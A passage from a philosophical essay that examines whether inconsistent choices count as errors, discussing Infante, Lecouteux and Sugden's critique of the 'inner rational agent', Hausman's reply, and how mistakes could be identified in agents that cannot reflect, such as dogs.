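Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to a picture of the mind that they find in much of behavioural economics. Economists who treat departures from the theory as errors seem to assume that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices. On this picture, removing the distortions would reveal the consistent preferences.

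Infante and his co-authors see no psychological evidence that an inconsistent agent would correct the choice. Suppose a man takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front. Even with full information, perfect attention and unlimited powers of reasoning, he may still feel more like eating whatever he sees first. He has no false beliefs about cake or fruit, and he hasn't reasoned badly, so it isn't clear what error an economist would remove to find his real preference.

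The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists need not believe in an inner agent. They can ask what someone would prefer if she were not making a particular mistake, as we often do with friends. If a friend orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, to which she is allergic, we don't need a theory of her mind to say that she doesn't really want it. That seems right, but it only helps when we can identify the mistake independently. In the cake example, the inconsistency is the only sign of a mistake.

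Bernheim and colleagues' method avoids part of the objection. They exclude choices that rest on a demonstrated misunderstanding, but they don't assume that the remaining choices are sound. An economist could use this method without expecting those choices to fit a single ranking. But their definition of an improvable choice still refers to the person's objective, and the man in the cafeteria may not have one that ranks cake and fruit.

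Nielsen and Rehbeck ask people whether they want to be consistent, rather than assuming that they do. But they still assume that the revised choices better reveal the preferences a person wants to express, and Infante and his co-authors could ask why we should think those preferences existed before the experiment.

We can avoid that assumption by treating the error as a failure to follow a principle the person accepts, rather than a failure to act on a hidden ranking. Savage's first answers broke a principle on which he was already building a theory, so he fell short of his own standard whether or not he had a settled preference between Gambles 3 and 4. This account is less convincing for a student who first saw the principle half an hour earlier. It also gives us no grounds to say the man in the cafeteria made a mistake, unless he thinks the position of the food shouldn't affect what he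 eats.

### Agents that cannot reflect

If a choice is a mistake only when the agent would correct it after an explanation, a dog never makes mistakes, because nobody can show a dog that its choices conflict. But a dog that waits at the door for an owner who has gone abroad seems to be wrong about something.

We could ask instead what the dog would do if it could reflect. The answer depends on what else we imagine changing. A dog that could follow Savage's argument would understand chance and money, and might want very different things. Its opinion of the real dog's choices would carry no more weight than ours.

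A better alternative is to look for correction without reflection. Suppose a dog digs for a bone, finds nothing, then digs again a metre away, where it finds the bone and stops. It behaves as if its first attempt had failed, and we don't have to assume that it accepts any rule. Ada's sigh as she cleared her calculator was similar evidence of a slip, and she sighed before anyone questioned her.

This kind of correction can reveal a slip or a false belief, because the agent finds that it has not got what it was after. It helps less when choices conflict but each turns out well. If a dog took chicken over beef, beef over fish and fish over chicken, it would enjoy every meal, and nothing would prompt it to try again. Ben also enjoys whatever he drinks, but someone can point out that his choices go in a circle and ask whether he minds.
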